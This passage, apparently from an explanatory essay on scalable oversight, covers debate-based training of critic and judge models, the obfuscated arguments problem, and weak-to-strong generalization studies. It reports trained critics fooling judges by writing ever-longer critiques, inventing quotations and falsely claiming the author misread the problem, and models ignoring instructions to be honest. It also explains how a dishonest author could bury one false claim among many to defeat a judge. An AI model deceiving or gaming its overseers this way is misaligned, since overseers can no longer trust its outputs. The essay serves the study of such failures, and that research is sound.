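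Kenton and colleagues tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For example, if half of the solutions are correct and the judge judges 80% of each kind correctly, the correlation is 0.6. The correlation declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. This is a direct sign that a judge can get worse at recognizing the model's mistakes during training, and that a critic can slow the decline. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which would be valuable on questions without an answer key, where a developer can't tell when to stop training.

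Part of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, so the model had less chance to learn how to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues mention these differences to explain why the debate runs took longer to peak. A single-model run at the same slow pace would show how much of the stability comes from slower training.

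The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every time. The researchers had to restrict critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error. They think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

With a weaker judge, which couldn't reason before answering, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the author had misread the problem. The judge usually believed it. Letting the author reply made the judge's verdicts more accurate, even though the replies also became aggressive. Elasky, by contrast, found that rebuttals add nothing, but Elasky's critics weren't trained to win and seldom made up flaws, so rebuttals had less to correct.

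Instructions to be honest didn't prevent this. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to attack as strongly as possible, but both groups ended up behaving the same way. The author model, when told to give wrong answers, likewise learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems.

In one alternative, the judge simply compared two solutions and picked the better one, as in the selection procedure at the start of this section. The researchers had hoped that a correct solution would make a wrong one easier to spot. But the model learned to exploit comparisons faster than verdicts on single solutions, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness.

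Kenton and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Wells and colleagues also trained models through debate on mathematics, with less encouraging results. The solutions became more accurate, but the critics increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy, since the starting model could already solve most of the problems and Wells's team had to limit the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement.

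Both experiments used problems with definite answers. In the inheritance quarrel, a critic could point out that the reply relies on one sister's account, which might stop the rater from rewarding it. But a debate can't reveal a fact that neither debater knows.

### Arguments too tangled to judge

Debate is meant to save the judge work because she only has to settle the point in dispute. Suppose a proof has 1,024 lines and one of them is wrong. The critic can say which half contains the error, then which half of that, and reach a single line after ten rounds. The judge can then check that line, even if she could never have read the whole proof.

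A critic's feedback can correct a wrong answer only if the critic can find the error. A dishonest author can split an argument into 100 plausible claims, one of which is false, so that nobody can find the false one without enormous effort. The critic may be sure that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to show the judge where the argument fails. If it picks a claim at random, it has a 1% chance of picking the false one. Theorists call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

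The judge has no good rule for arguments in which the critic can't locate an error. If she accepts them all, dishonest authors will win by being complicated, but if she rejects them, she will also reject long arguments that are correct. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol called prover–estimator debate to reduce this problem, but their result is theoretical, and the experiments above used simpler forms of debate.

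Kenton's experiment suggests that even an error the critic can find may be hard to convey. The researchers trained two critics with the correct answers available. One was rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. The other was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too erratic for the critic to learn from.

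### Learning more than the raters know

Critiques and debate are meant to improve the rater's verdicts. A model might also learn the right lesson from imperfect verdicts. This is easier when the mistakes are random, because they contain no pattern to learn. When the mistakes are systematic, the outcome depends on how the model generalizes.

Suppose raters check short proofs reliably but approve long ones whenever they look polished. A model trained on all of these labels will fit them best by predicting what raters approve. If the developer trains only on the short proofs, predicting approval and predicting correctness fit the labels equally well. A large model may already have learned much about correctness from its training text, and the labels might teach it to use that knowledge. It might then judge long proofs by correctness too, even though the raters could not show it how.

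Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human rater. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure, which later studies adopted. The researcher first trains the small model on correct labels. It then labels new examples, mistakes included, and a larger model trains on those labels. Finally, a second copy of the larger model trains on correct labels, to show what it could have achieved. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

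$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 50%. A student that only copied its supervisor would score 0%, and one that did worse would score below 0%. Kenton's 45% uses the same fraction, but with a model trained on the judge's verdicts in place of the weak supervisor, so the two kinds of figure aren't comparable.

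Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on language tasks using labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. They also rewarded GPT-4 during training for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels, and it reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5. Results were much worse for reward models, which usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on ground-truth labels, and almost never more than 20%.

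That weak result comes from the test closest to RLHF, but the "correct" labels in that test were people's preferences between answers. The result therefore shows that a large model learns little about human preferences from a small model's imperfect imitation of them, but leaves open whether a large model could learn what is true from people who are sometimes wrong.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested what happens when a strong model is trained on a weak model's labels for examples unlike those the weak model learned from. On 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the strong model ended up worse than the weak one. A developer would face a similar situation if raters had experience with short proofs but had to label long ones.

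*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) trained chat models on preference signals from weaker models and found larger improvements when the two were close in size. A 7-billion-parameter model gained more from another of the same size than from one with 1.5 billion parameters. This suggests the method works best when developers need it least, although the study also found that larger models made better use of weak signals.

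A small model is also an imperfect stand-in for a person. Its mistakes may seem arbitrary and be hard for a larger model to learn. People's mistakes follow familiar patterns that appear throughout the text models train on, so a strong model could learn to predict them very accurately. If it can already predict which wrong proofs a tired mathematician would approve, training it on such mathematicians' labels may teach it to write those proofs.

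Developers could test this with human raters on questions whose answers the developers know but the raters don't. They would train one copy of a model on the raters' labels for questions the raters can check, train another on correct labels for harder questions, and compare the two on the harder questions. They couldn't calculate the performance gap recovered on conceptual questions, because there are no correct labels for training the second copy.
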